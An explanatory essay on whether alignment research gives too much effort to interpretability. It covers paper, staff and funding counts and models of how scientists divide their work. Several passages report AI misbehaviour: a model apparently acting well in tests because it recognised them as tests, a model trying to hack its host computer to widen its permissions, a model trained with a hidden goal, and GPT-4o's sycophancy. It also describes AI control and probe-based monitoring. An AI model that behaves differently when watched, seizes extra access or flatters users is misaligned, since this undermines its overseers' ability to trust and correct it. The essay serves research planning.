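# Is alignment research over-invested in interpretability? What models of scientific herding suggest

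## What does it mean to say that interpretability gets too much effort?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is needed because training a model does not reveal what the model has learned or how it will act in situations that training did not cover. Developers choose a training procedure and a large body of data instead of writing the model's behaviour by hand, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well.

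Researchers approach this problem through several lines of research, or agendas, each with its own methods and account of how it would reduce risk. Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, is one of the largest. Some critics, including leading interpretability researchers, think it attracts too many people. Whether they are right depends first on what "too many" means.

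### What interpretability researchers do

When a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, or change them partway through and see how the output changes. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared the field to biology because training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that nobody designed to be understandable.

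The simplest tool is the probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. Researchers collect activations from cases with the property and cases without it, then fit a rule that separates them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the field, describes a probe that the AI company Anthropic built for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspected that the model behaved well in some safety tests because it could tell they were tests. The probe, run during the experiments, detected that awareness between 8 and 17% of the time. Such a probe detects only the property researchers chose in advance, and explains little about how the model works.

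Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, without a specific question in mind. On the usual account, a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. The SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite this activity as a few active "features" that people can label. Anthropic applied one to episodes in which the model Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain wider permissions, and found active features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. Blocking the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive. Astral Codex Ten explains that these features had been part of thoughts that held the model back. The labels were reasonable, but they didn't show how the features affected the model's behavior.

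A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. If a text mentions a "Zorvan Pell" and the word "Zorvan" comes up again a page later, a language model will probably predict "Pell" next, even though the name never appeared in its training data. One component has marked each word with the word that came before it. A later component finds the word marked "Zorvan", which is "Pell", and raises its probability. Researchers call the later component an induction head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses it repeatedly as a case study. Researchers can check such an account by disabling a component and seeing whether the prediction fails.

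Circuits are central to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations by breaking them into understandable parts. Within it, ambitious interpretability aims for a complete or nearly complete account of how a model works. Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever internal or external method solves a concrete safety problem, and measures success by progress on that problem.

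Researchers draw the boundaries of interpretability differently. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to establish cause and effect, so an ordinary probe does not qualify until someone uses its results to change the model. Nanda counts probes, though he admits that some of his listeners would not. Two people who complain that interpretability is too big may therefore have quite different amounts of work in mind.

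### The other agendas

Many of the alternatives rely on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. Others involve changing how the model learns or working on theory.

- Training methods and human feedback shape behaviour directly: people, or models standing in for them, rate answers, and training favours the kinds of answer that rate well.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people could not check unaided.
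- Robustness research hardens models against inputs designed to defeat their safeguards. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could, for example, help somebody build a biological weapon.
- Model organisms are models to which researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it.
- AI control designs monitoring and restrictions that should prevent harm even if a model is working against its developers.
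- Multi-agent safety studies failures that arise when many AI systems interact.
- Theory and agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to clarify ideas such as agency, optimisation and trust. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, runs a track for this work on the assumption that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems.

A large developer usually pursues several of these at once. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate teams at Google DeepMind for oversight, interpretability, risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control, among others.

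The agendas compete for people, money and computing time, but work on one can also help another. In one Anthropic study that Nanda described, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and set several teams to find it, some of which had an SAE. The study needed a model organism to test interpretability. Probes can also make AI control cheaper. Nanda estimated that if a probe screens everything a model does and passes only the most suspicious 1% to an expensive monitor, the cost of monitoring falls about a hundredfold. Taking people out of interpretability could therefore make some of the competing agendas less productive too.

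### Over-investment is a claim about the margin

A research agenda gets too much effort when moving some of its researchers or money to another agenda would raise the overall expected benefit. This depends on the agendas' marginal returns, which are the extra expected benefit from adding one more researcher or dollar to each.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with 60 in interpretability and 5 in scalable oversight. If one more interpretability researcher would add three units of benefit and one more oversight researcher would add two, interpretability has too few people, even at 60% of the field. If those benefits were swapped, the same 60% would be too many. A large share alone therefore doesn't show that interpretability gets too much effort, because a community that divides its effort well will put many people into its best agenda.

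A good track record does not show whether interpretability gets too much effort either, because it reflects the combined results of all past work. The first fifty researchers might have produced excellent work and left little for the next fifty to do. The return from each added researcher often falls as the best projects are taken and experienced mentors run short. It can also rise for a while, when a project needs a full team before it produces anything.

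Barez and colleagues write that heavy spending on mechanistic interpretability at the expense of other approaches could leave AI systems less safe overall, and that anyone planning a large investment should first estimate its marginal safety gain against other uses of the same resources. By contrast, *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that interpretability should become a first-class objective of AI research because methods that look only at behaviour may miss deceptive reasoning. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a research agenda can be indispensable and still have more people than it can use well.

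The answer also depends on which researchers would move to other subfields. Nanda said he would be much less effective in another subfield, because he thrives on short feedback loops and finds the problems of interpretability beautiful. He advised people without a strong preference to choose something more neglected. So too many students could be entering interpretability even if no established researcher should leave.

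Whether interpretability gets too much effort also depends on the alternative. Nanda thinks a much larger share of the AI field should work on safety, including interpretability. His complaint is about how effort is divided within safety research. Wiblin's summary of the interview says mechanistic interpretability is "probably too popular" relative to other alignment work. An interpretability researcher who leaves to build commercial products does nothing to correct that imbalance.

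Whether interpretability gets too much effort also depends on the time horizon. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a particular model, he would rely in the near term on a massive programme of adversarial behavioural testing. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Someone who expects the decisive period to come within two years could accept everything Potts says about the methods and still put less money into interpretability than he would.

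### A wrong share and a herded share

Herding means following others' choice of approach more than their evidence warrants. It can occur without over-investment, so evidence of herding is not enough to show that interpretability gets too much effort.

Suppose ten researchers are choosing between two agendas, A and B. They all study the evidence carefully and conclude that A has a 60% chance of solving the problem and B has a 40% chance, and that the two outcomes are independent. Either agenda needs only five people to have its full chance of success, and the problem is solved if either one succeeds. Each researcher joins the agenda more likely to work, so all ten join A and the chance of success is 60%. If they had split evenly, it would have been 76%, since both agendas would fail only 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). The researchers allocated their effort badly even though none of them copied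 the others or misread the evidence.

Suppose we change one assumption, so that neither agenda can succeed with fewer than ten people. One researcher studies the evidence and joins A, and the other nine follow her without looking at any evidence themselves. This is pure herding, and it produces the best possible allocation. But that result depends on her reading the evidence correctly, because if she had misread it and joined B, the nine would have followed her just as readily.

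The remedies differ accordingly. When careful individuals all choose the favourite agenda, better evidence will not help, because they have already read the existing evidence correctly. Somebody, perhaps a funder, has to make the less popular agenda worth joining. When people copy one another, it may help if they form and state their own judgements before learning what others chose. If a herd happens to have chosen the right agenda, there is no reason to move anyone, though the agenda's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

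*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post, shows how easily a claim about the field's size gets mixed with a claim about why it grew. It describes alignment as "increasingly dominated by interpretability" and suggests a commercial reason, that seeing inside their models could help AI companies make those models more capable. That motive might explain growth, but it would not show that the next researcher could do more good elsewhere. Whether interpretability has grown relative to other safety research also depends on the measure. By the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026), the share of safety papers devoted to interpretability and understanding fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025.

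A field can also attract too many people without herding. Nanda attributes much of interpretability's appeal to fascinating problems, good teaching materials and how little computing power beginners need. Students who join for these reasons may not be imitating anyone, but they aren't responding to evidence about safety either. The result can still be a bandwagon, which is a fast movement of researchers, money and students into one approach, whatever the cause.

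People also disagree about the balance within interpretability, where some kinds of work may have too many researchers and others too few. Nanda thinks the fraction of researchers pursuing ambitious reverse engineering is too high, though he would not want it to be zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* likewise urges more researchers, "on the margin", to take the pragmatic approach. A person could agree with both and still think the field as a whole is the right size, or too small. Supporters of ambitious interpretability answer that real safety requires a complete understanding, in which case the pragmatic turn is leaving too few researchers on the work that matters most. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations, including studying how models change during training and automating the analysis, and they regard how to divide resources among the six as an open problem.

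### What evidence could help

Counts of papers, researchers and grants measure interpretability's share of alignment research, and finer counts can measure the mix of work within interpretability. They don't measure returns. Comparing them with the dates of important results can show whether people moved into the field before or after the evidence appeared, which is relevant to herding.

Formal models show which division of effort is best under stated assumptions, and when copying leads a community to a worse one. In the crude example of ten researchers above, changing a single assumption about team size moved the best allocation from an even split to everyone in A. A model is therefore only as useful as our reasons to believe that its assumptions fit alignment research.

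History can show how earlier bandwagons ended if someone chooses the cases fairly. Potts points out that people once dismissed neural networks, number theory and information theory as obscure or irrelevant. A critic could answer with a list of fashionable fields that came to little. Both lists have the same flaw, because whoever compiles them already knows how each field turned out.

The most direct way to judge whether interpretability gets too much effort is to compare its results with those of other methods on the same problem. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. Behavioural evidence revealed the problem, and changes to training and to the model's standing instructions fixed it. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no meaningful part. This is only weak evidence against interpretability, because flattery is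 easy to see in a model's answers. A model that was hiding something would be a fairer test.

Expert judgement also provides some evidence. Nanda has spent his career in interpretability, so his view that it draws too many people runs against his own interest and deserves some weight. But he told listeners not to assume he was right, and he had already changed his mind once about ambitious reverse engineering. Judging whether interpretability draws too many people also requires estimating what the same researchers would achieve in oversight, control or theory, where an interpretability specialist may have no special knowledge.

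## How much of alignment research is interpretability?

No one has counted all alignment research, but several people have counted parts of it: conference papers, company papers, staff and grants. Most of them counted "AI safety", which is broader than alignment because it also includes work against deliberate misuse. They also defined interpretability differently from one another, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

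### Papers

The largest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, appeared in July 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract, picked out the papers on AI safety, and assigned each to one of 17 areas. Of the 2,328 safety papers it identified, 657 (28%) were on interpretability. Alignment training came second with 457 (20%). Adversarial robustness had 298, red-teaming 286, safeguards 199 and scalable oversight 164 (7%).

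Papers from 2024 onwards make up 91% of the total, so the 28% mostly reflects the last three years. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *Whose Safety?* found that interpretability's share has declined since 2020, which seems to conflict with this. But the three conferences accepted only 26 safety papers in 2020 and 31 in 2021, so a slightly different definition of safety could easily change which area came first in those years.

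The definition also affects interpretability's share in recent years. The language model could also place a paper in a class that combined truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI (an older body of work on explaining models' decisions). Moving some of those papers into AI safety would raise interpretability's share.

But many of the 657 papers may come from academics who had no safety aim. The study did not score papers for relevance to serious risks. A search of the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders verified a link for only about 600. For 2026 the figure was 150 out of 954. The lack of a link is weak evidence about anyone's motives, and by the study's own estimate, the search missed around 10% of affiliations. Still, most of this research comes from outside the organisations people usually have in mind when they talk about the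 alignment field.

Conference papers are also a skewed sample of safety work, much of which appears only in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. The study presents its results as showing how safety enters mainstream machine learning. An agenda whose researchers mostly write blog posts will look smaller than it is, which makes interpretability look larger by comparison.

Interpretability's share is lower among preprints. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset on the field's history up to June 2026, includes keyword searches of arXiv, where many researchers post papers before formal publication. A search for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. (The match with the conference total is a coincidence.) A separate search for all safety papers found 351 and 3,813 in those years. Dividing the first count by the second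 gives interpretability a share of 20% in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These shares are rough because a paper can match the first search without matching the second.

The counts depend heavily on the choice of keywords. The interpretability search originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched many general machine learning papers, and removing it cut the count severalfold. A similar search for reinforcement learning from human feedback and related training methods found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, nearly three times as many as interpretability. These methods began as safety research and are now a standard part of building commercial models. If all of that work still counts as alignment, interpretability is a distant second.

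Interpretability's share of company research is similar to its share at the conferences. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the one category that fits it best. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers (24%), compared with 31 (39%) for improving human feedback, 10 for robustness and 9 for safety evaluations.

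The search behind this count missed some relevant work. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's forum post about the report, *IAPS* (2024), the Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that the count had missed about half of his company's output on mechanistic interpretability. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts comparable to Anthropic updates that the count included, and two more papers that would qualify under a definition as loose as the one for human feedback. Adding the first three papers raises interpretability's share to 27%, and adding all seven items raises it to 30%. These percentages are probably too high, because nobody searched similarly for missing papers in the other categories. Delaney replied that the search had relied on keywords in titles and on links from the companies' websites, which would miss papers on any subject.

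Unpublished work probably biases the count the other way. Delaney and colleagues note that companies can publish mechanistic interpretability with little risk, whereas some robustness results would help attackers. Interpretability may therefore make up a smaller share of companies' research than of their publications.

Even published work is easy to miss. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified the research posts of the same three companies and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the count had left out.

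### People

Counting staff avoids the problem that some agendas produce more papers per person. A September 2025 list of 70 technical AI safety organisations, each placed in a single category, puts their combined staff at 645 full-time equivalents. The ten interpretability organisations account for 122 of these, or 19%.

The list counts Anthropic's whole safety staff, 40 of those 122 people, under interpretability. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, interpretability is only one of the company's 13 safety teams. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 of 605 staff, or 14%. But that leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, because the list puts all 30 of that company's staff under "miscellaneous". If half of Anthropic's 40 and a third of Google DeepMind's 30 worked on interpretability, the share would be 17%.

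The staff numbers are rough estimates from websites. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 staff, but a researcher there put the number of technical staff at about 18. The list also leaves out many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

The *Shallow review* estimates staff by agenda, which avoids putting a whole company in one category. Its 14 interpretability entries add up to between 384 and 934 people. All the entries with estimates, apart from post-training, add up to between 1,142 and 2,872, so interpretability's share is about a third at both ends. The review estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. Adding 500 people to the total lowers interpretability's share to between 23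 and 28%.

These shares are less precise than the agreement between the low and high ends suggests. Interpretability would have 17% of the people if the low estimates were right for it and the high ones were right for everything else except post-training, and 55% in the reverse case. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same person can appear under several agendas.

The review also defines interpretability broadly, including data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to training examples, and research comparing how models and humans learn. Excluding both lowers interpretability's share from a third to about 30%. Agent foundations and debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue before a human judge, have no staff estimates. Including them would lower interpretability's share further.

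The same review estimates that, within interpretability, 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering, 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. The difference in papers is larger. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page on the review's website, lists 202 papers, including 44 on sparse methods, 33 on reverse engineering and only 3 under the pragmatic heading. Other practical work is listed under separate headings, with 11 papers on lie detectors and 11 on monitoring concepts such as deception. Counting those, practical work has 25 papers, against 77 for reverse engineering and sparse methods combined.

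### Money and computing power

Grant records seem to show that interpretability receives almost no funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $763.6 million in itemised grants, of which only $1.04 million (0.14%) is categorised as interpretability. Evaluations account for about $96.7 million, and field-building, which includes fellowships and other support for new researchers, accounts for $326.1 million.

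This tiny share reflects how people classify grants more than who pays for interpretability. A fellowship that supports a student working on sparse autoencoders can count as field-building. Grants to whole organisations are also hard to classify. Redwood Research received about $32 million between 2021 and 2023, and the dataset puts all of it under AI control. Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023, so the dataset labels the earlier grants by what the organisation later became known for.

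The dataset also misses much of the recent money. It includes $177 million in itemised grants from the whole history of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient gave $400 million through 226 grants in 2025 alone and expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

A single grant could overturn the interpretability figure. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside models during training, merged with an organisation called Resolution. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Not all of that should count as interpretability funding, but if even 1% ($1.6 million) does, it exceeds the dataset's interpretability total for all years combined.

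Some funders now set money aside for interpretability. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. One award at the top of that range would nearly double the dataset's total. Other calls cover many agendas. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set aside roughly $40 million for a list of technical research areas.

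Private investors have put much more money into interpretability than the recorded grants have. Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for understanding and editing models, raised $50 million, according to *Announcing our $50M Series A*. It then raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026). The historical dataset counts only the first round among its $268.5 million of investment in safety start-ups, so interpretability's share is 19%. Adding the second round raises the share to 48%, so the figure depends heavily on one company's fundraising. Investors expect a return, so some of this money will pay for commercial products that do little for safety.

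AI companies also pay for their own interpretability teams, and the grant and investment totals don't include those salaries. The records don't support any single percentage for interpretability's share of the money.

None of these counts includes computing power, which is even harder to divide among research agendas. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models. Other agendas may need much more computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, a major backer of scalable oversight, though it disbanded the team in May 2024. If interpretability researchers typically use less computing power than their colleagues, interpretability's share of computing power will be smaller than its share of researchers.

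### Which agendas get little attention

The table compares interpretability with six other areas. The conference papers run from 2019 to mid-2026, the company papers are those that Delaney and colleagues counted, and the staff figures are sums from the *Shallow review*.

| Agenda | Conference papers | Company papers | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 19 (mechanistic only) | 384–934 |
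| Training methods and human feedback | 457 | 31 | 500+ |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Part of human feedback | 3–30, without debate |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 0 | 20–25 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 27 (agent foundations only) | No category | 14–73, without agent foundations |
| AI control | 9 | 0 | 5–50 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 1 | No separate estimate |

Two other categories had only two papers each from the companies: safety by design, which aims to build systems with safety guarantees from the start, and unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from models. Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms to progress slowly without outside support, because companies had little incentive to pursue them.

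Some of these low numbers are misleading. Control researchers evidently publish elsewhere, since the *Shallow review* lists 22 works on AI control from about one year, more than twice as many as the three conferences accepted in eight years.

Giving each paper only one label undercounts work on model organisms. Both the *Shallow review* and the historical dataset place Anthropic's hidden-goal study under interpretability, although it also depended on a model organism. When several agendas use the same method, a single label can credit that method with all of their joint work.

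The evidence of neglect is stronger for multi-agent safety and theory, where both the paper counts and the staff estimates are low. Many of the theoretical agendas have one to ten people each, and one of them, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents covering both humans and AI, has three. An agenda that small can lose a large part of its workforce when one person leaves.

### A reasonable range

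Leaving money and computing power aside, interpretability probably makes up between 15 and 35% of current technical safety research. The lower figures come from searches for mechanistic work and from the list of specialist organisations. The higher figures come from broader definitions that include probes and data attribution but leave out most commercial post-training. By these estimates, interpretability is one of the largest agendas.

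The range is too wide to show whether interpretability's share has risen or fallen in the past few years. The estimates also count both people who chose the subject to reduce risks from AI and academics who would have studied neural networks anyway. Many of those academics could not easily move to another safety agenda.

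## How should a research community divide its effort among rival approaches?

Most mathematical models of this question derive from the one in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. Kitcher began with eighteenth-century chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. If every chemist worked on whichever theory the evidence favoured, an experiment that shifted the odds from 51 to 49 for phlogiston to 51 to 49 against it would make the whole profession change sides. With the odds so close, the profession would do better to keep people on both theories.

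Even if all researchers agree about which approach is most promising, they still have to decide how many of them should work on it. A chemist can have good reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably wrong, but only if enough other people are working on the better one.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose that N researchers can each use one of two methods, A or B. If n of them use A, it succeeds with probability p₁(n), and B succeeds with probability p₂(N − n). To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, so the chance of solving the problem is the sum p₁(n) + p₂(N − n). If both can succeed, the same sum gives the expected number of successes, which is a suitable measure as long as each success is worth the same.

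Kitcher first considered methods with diminishing returns, where each new person adds less than the one before:

p₁(n) = a(1 − e^(−kn)) and p₂(m) = b(1 − e^(−km))

Here a and b are the ceilings, the chances of success that the two methods would approach with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises as people are added.

One more researcher on A adds about kae^(−kn), and one more on B adds about kbe^(−k(N−n)). If the first amount is larger, moving somebody from B to A raises the total, and if the second is larger, moving somebody the other way does. The total is therefore highest when the two are equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

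n = N/2 + ln(a/b)/(2k)

The division starts with half the community on each method, then moves some people to the more promising one. Fewer people move when adding researchers quickly improves a method's prospects.

With 100 researchers, a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and k = 1/20, A is twice as promising as B, but the formula gives A only about 57 researchers (n = 50 + 10 × ln 2). The table compares this split with some others.

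| Researchers on A / B | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.551 | 0.275 | 0.826 |
| 57 / 43 | 0.565 | 0.265 | 0.830 |
| 72 / 28 | 0.584 | 0.226 | 0.810 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.593 | 0.118 | 0.711 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |

An even split is almost as good as the best one, and putting 72 people on A is only two percentage points worse than the best split. A moderate tilt does little harm because, near the best split, a person adds about as much working on A as on B. Putting everyone on A is 23 points worse, mostly because it leaves nobody on B, while the last 28 people on A together add barely one point.

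The loss from concentrating on one method depends on how quickly returns diminish as people join it. In this example, 20 people achieve 63% of what a method could ever deliver, and 60 people achieve 95%. If reaching 63% instead takes 100 people, the best split is about 85/15, with a total of 0.385, and putting everyone on A gives 0.379. The difference is small because the hundredth person on A is still doing useful work. Anyone who uses this model to argue that interpretability has too many people therefore needs evidence that its recent recruits add much less than its early ones did.

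### What researchers do when they want credit

Nobody assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asked where they would go if left to themselves. If each simply chose the more promising method, all 100 would choose A. He compared them with a community of "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize for solving the problem. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a person using A wins with probability p₁(n)/n. Kitcher likened this to a lottery in which each new ticket holder reduces everyone else's chance of winning. A researcher will leave A for B if

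p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

People stop switching when the average chance per person is about the same on both sides. In the example this happens at 72/28, where everyone has about a 0.8% chance of the prize. Kitcher gave a shortcut for when both methods are close to their ceilings, which is that people divide in proportion to a and b. Here that would be 67/33, but 33 people are too few to bring B close to its ceiling, so a few of them choose A instead.

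The credit-seekers divide themselves so that average returns are equal, but the total is highest when marginal returns are equal. At 72/28, one more person on B would add about four and a half times as much to the total as one more on A. Nobody moves, because each person on A gets an equal share of the credit for a success that the others would probably have achieved without her. A is therefore over-invested by the definition given earlier, but moving to the best split would raise the total only from 0.81 to 0.83.

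Even so, the egoists do far better than the high-minded community that put everyone on A. Kitcher concluded that the desire for fame could help science by spreading researchers across rival approaches.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this idea to the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. He explained the rule as a way to allocate researchers among projects. According to Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, he compared it with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards researchers according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the example above, Marge would produce the 57/43 split. The priority rule would draw more people to the project with the higher ceiling than Marge would, because people on the weaker project are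 more likely to be beaten to the discovery.

Strevens argued that this extra tilt is useful when a second success adds little. Suppose A and B succeed or fail independently, and society needs only one success. Extra effort on B is then wasted whenever A succeeds, which is more than half the time, while extra effort on A is wasted only when B succeeds, about a quarter of the time. The best split therefore moves further toward A, from 57/43 to about 63/37. The priority rule also shifts people toward A, though not necessarily by the right amount.

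Concentration also does less harm in this case. The chance of at least one success is 0.68 at the best split and 0.60 with everyone on A, a loss of about nine percentage points (calculated before rounding), compared with 23 in the previous case. Alignment probably lies between the two cases. A probe that detects deception would be less useful to a developer who also had a good method of oversight than to one who had nothing else, but it would still be useful.

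In practice, credit is less concentrated than the priority rule implies. Stein (2021) studied races in structural biology, where a public database of protein structures shows when separate teams were pursuing the same result. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish than the winners, and received 20% fewer citations. Giving losers this much credit may weaken the incentive for researchers to spread out across methods. In Kitcher's lottery, a crowded method is unattractive because many people share one prize. If everyone on a successful method received full credit, each person would choose the method more likely to succeed, and the whole community could choose A.

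Credit can also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that scientists tend to credit a discovery to the first person they hear made it. Economists, for example, credit Thomas Schelling with a famous model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, although James Sakoda had published a more general version earlier. If well-connected researchers can expect credit for work that others did first, the rewards no longer guide people towards the best division of labour. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the priority rule can fail.

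### When an approach needs a critical mass

When returns diminish, the first person to work on a neglected approach adds more than anyone who follows. Kitcher also considered methods that need a full team. The chance that such a method succeeds rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, and stops rising once the team is large enough.

The best division now depends on that number. If the ceilings stay at 0.6 and 0.3 and each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, any split that gives both methods at least 30 people achieves the maximum total of 0.90. If each method needs 100 people, it is better to put everyone on A. That gives 0.60, while the 57/43 split that was best before gives only 0.48, because neither method has enough people to work well.

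The need for a critical mass can also trap credit-seekers on one method. Suppose again that each method needs 30 people, but that all 100 are on A, where each person has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to B alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody moves, even though A would lose nothing if they left. If eight people move together, each has a chance of nearly 0.7%. Others then gain by following them, until about 67 people are on A and 33 on B, and the total reaches 0.90.

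Kitcher pointed out that laboratories can make such moves, because when a director switches approaches, the graduate students switch too. He concluded that some "local autocracy" could make science more flexible. A funder that pays for a whole team at once could do the same.

Some neglected alignment agendas have fewer than ten researchers. If each added researcher contributes less than the last, one more person would help most in these agendas. But if an agenda needs a critical mass, one more person might achieve almost nothing, while ten might achieve a great deal. A funder can't tell from the headcount which case applies, and so has to know how the work is done before deciding whether to support one researcher, a team or nobody.

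Increasing returns can also come from an approach's popularity. De Langhe and Greiff (2010) objected in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* that the researchers in Kitcher's model compete for a prize of fixed size, whereas in practice the value of solving a problem depends on how many people care about it. Researchers who share methods and standards compete with one another, but they all benefit when more people join, because the new members provide collaborators and an audience.

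In one simulation, 1,000 researchers chose among five schools of thought. Each researcher scored every school by adding a random personal preference between 0 and 1 to a weight times the school's share of past output. With a weight of zero, the schools stayed about equal. With a weight of 0.75, and new researchers replacing old ones, one school grew to more than 40% of the community and later lost its lead. With a weight of 1 or more, one school attracted every researcher and kept them. Small differences at the start decided which school won, and the simulation didn't include differences in quality.

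Competition for credit may therefore spread people out within a school while the school takes over the whole field. Interpretability has not taken over alignment, so if the model applies at all, the weight on popularity must be below 1. The simulation doesn't determine how far below 1 it is, and nobody has measured the weight for a real field.

### When researchers don't know the odds

The calculations so far require researchers to know how many people use each method and how a method's chance of success rises as more people join it. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that real scientists know either and tested what happens when they don't.

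In one simulation, 500 researchers chose between two projects. Both offered the same reward and had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. Researchers were rewarded under the Marge scheme and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance. When everyone could see everyone else, most chose the harder project, which was the correct division. When they could see no further than 12 units, or about 37% of the simulated space, a majority chose the easier project. Below 7 units, or about 13% of the space, nobody worked on the harder one.

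The simulated researchers chose badly because they counted only the colleagues they could see. Both projects looked short of people to each of them, and a small team achieves more on an easy project, so the easy one looked better. A real researcher would guess that the field was bigger than her own circle. Muldoon and Weisberg replied that her circle would be a biased sample, since people mostly know others who do similar work, and that she would also need to know the field's total size. Alignment researchers have surveys, but even those leave the size of interpretability uncertain by a factor of more than two.

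Wrong beliefs about difficulty did less damage. In a second set of simulations, everyone could see the whole field but had different opinions about how easy each project was, which were right on average. When the projects had ease values of 0.02 and 0.03, only 7% of the researchers ended up on the wrong project, even with individual errors that had a standard deviation of 0.02. When one project was much easier than the other, the figure rose to nearly 12%. In the example of 100 researchers, the community would lose less than half a percentage point if seven people moved from B to A. But this result depends on errors mostly cancelling out, which they won't do if a whole field overrates the same approach.

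When these simulations had 500 researchers, their mistakes always led too many of them to choose the easier project. Muldoon and Weisberg argued that the priority rule would make this overcrowding worse by pushing still more people towards that project. Strevens's case for the rule assumes that researchers start with accurate information, so this weakens it.

Muldoon and Weisberg also questioned what it means to give a research programme a 60% chance of success when people will try it only once. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain combustion, so in one sense its chance was always zero. They concluded that these probabilities can only be bets, so two informed people can use the same formula and reach different divisions of labour.

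### Researchers who search as they go

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, had already built a model in which nobody knows the odds in advance. They represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and similar approaches lie next to each other. A square's height is the importance of what its approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two smooth hills. Researchers start on the flat part and learn a square's height by visiting it.

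Kitcher's model concerns how many people should work on each approach. The landscape model is used to compare three ways they might choose their next approach. Independent researchers ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited and found to be higher. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

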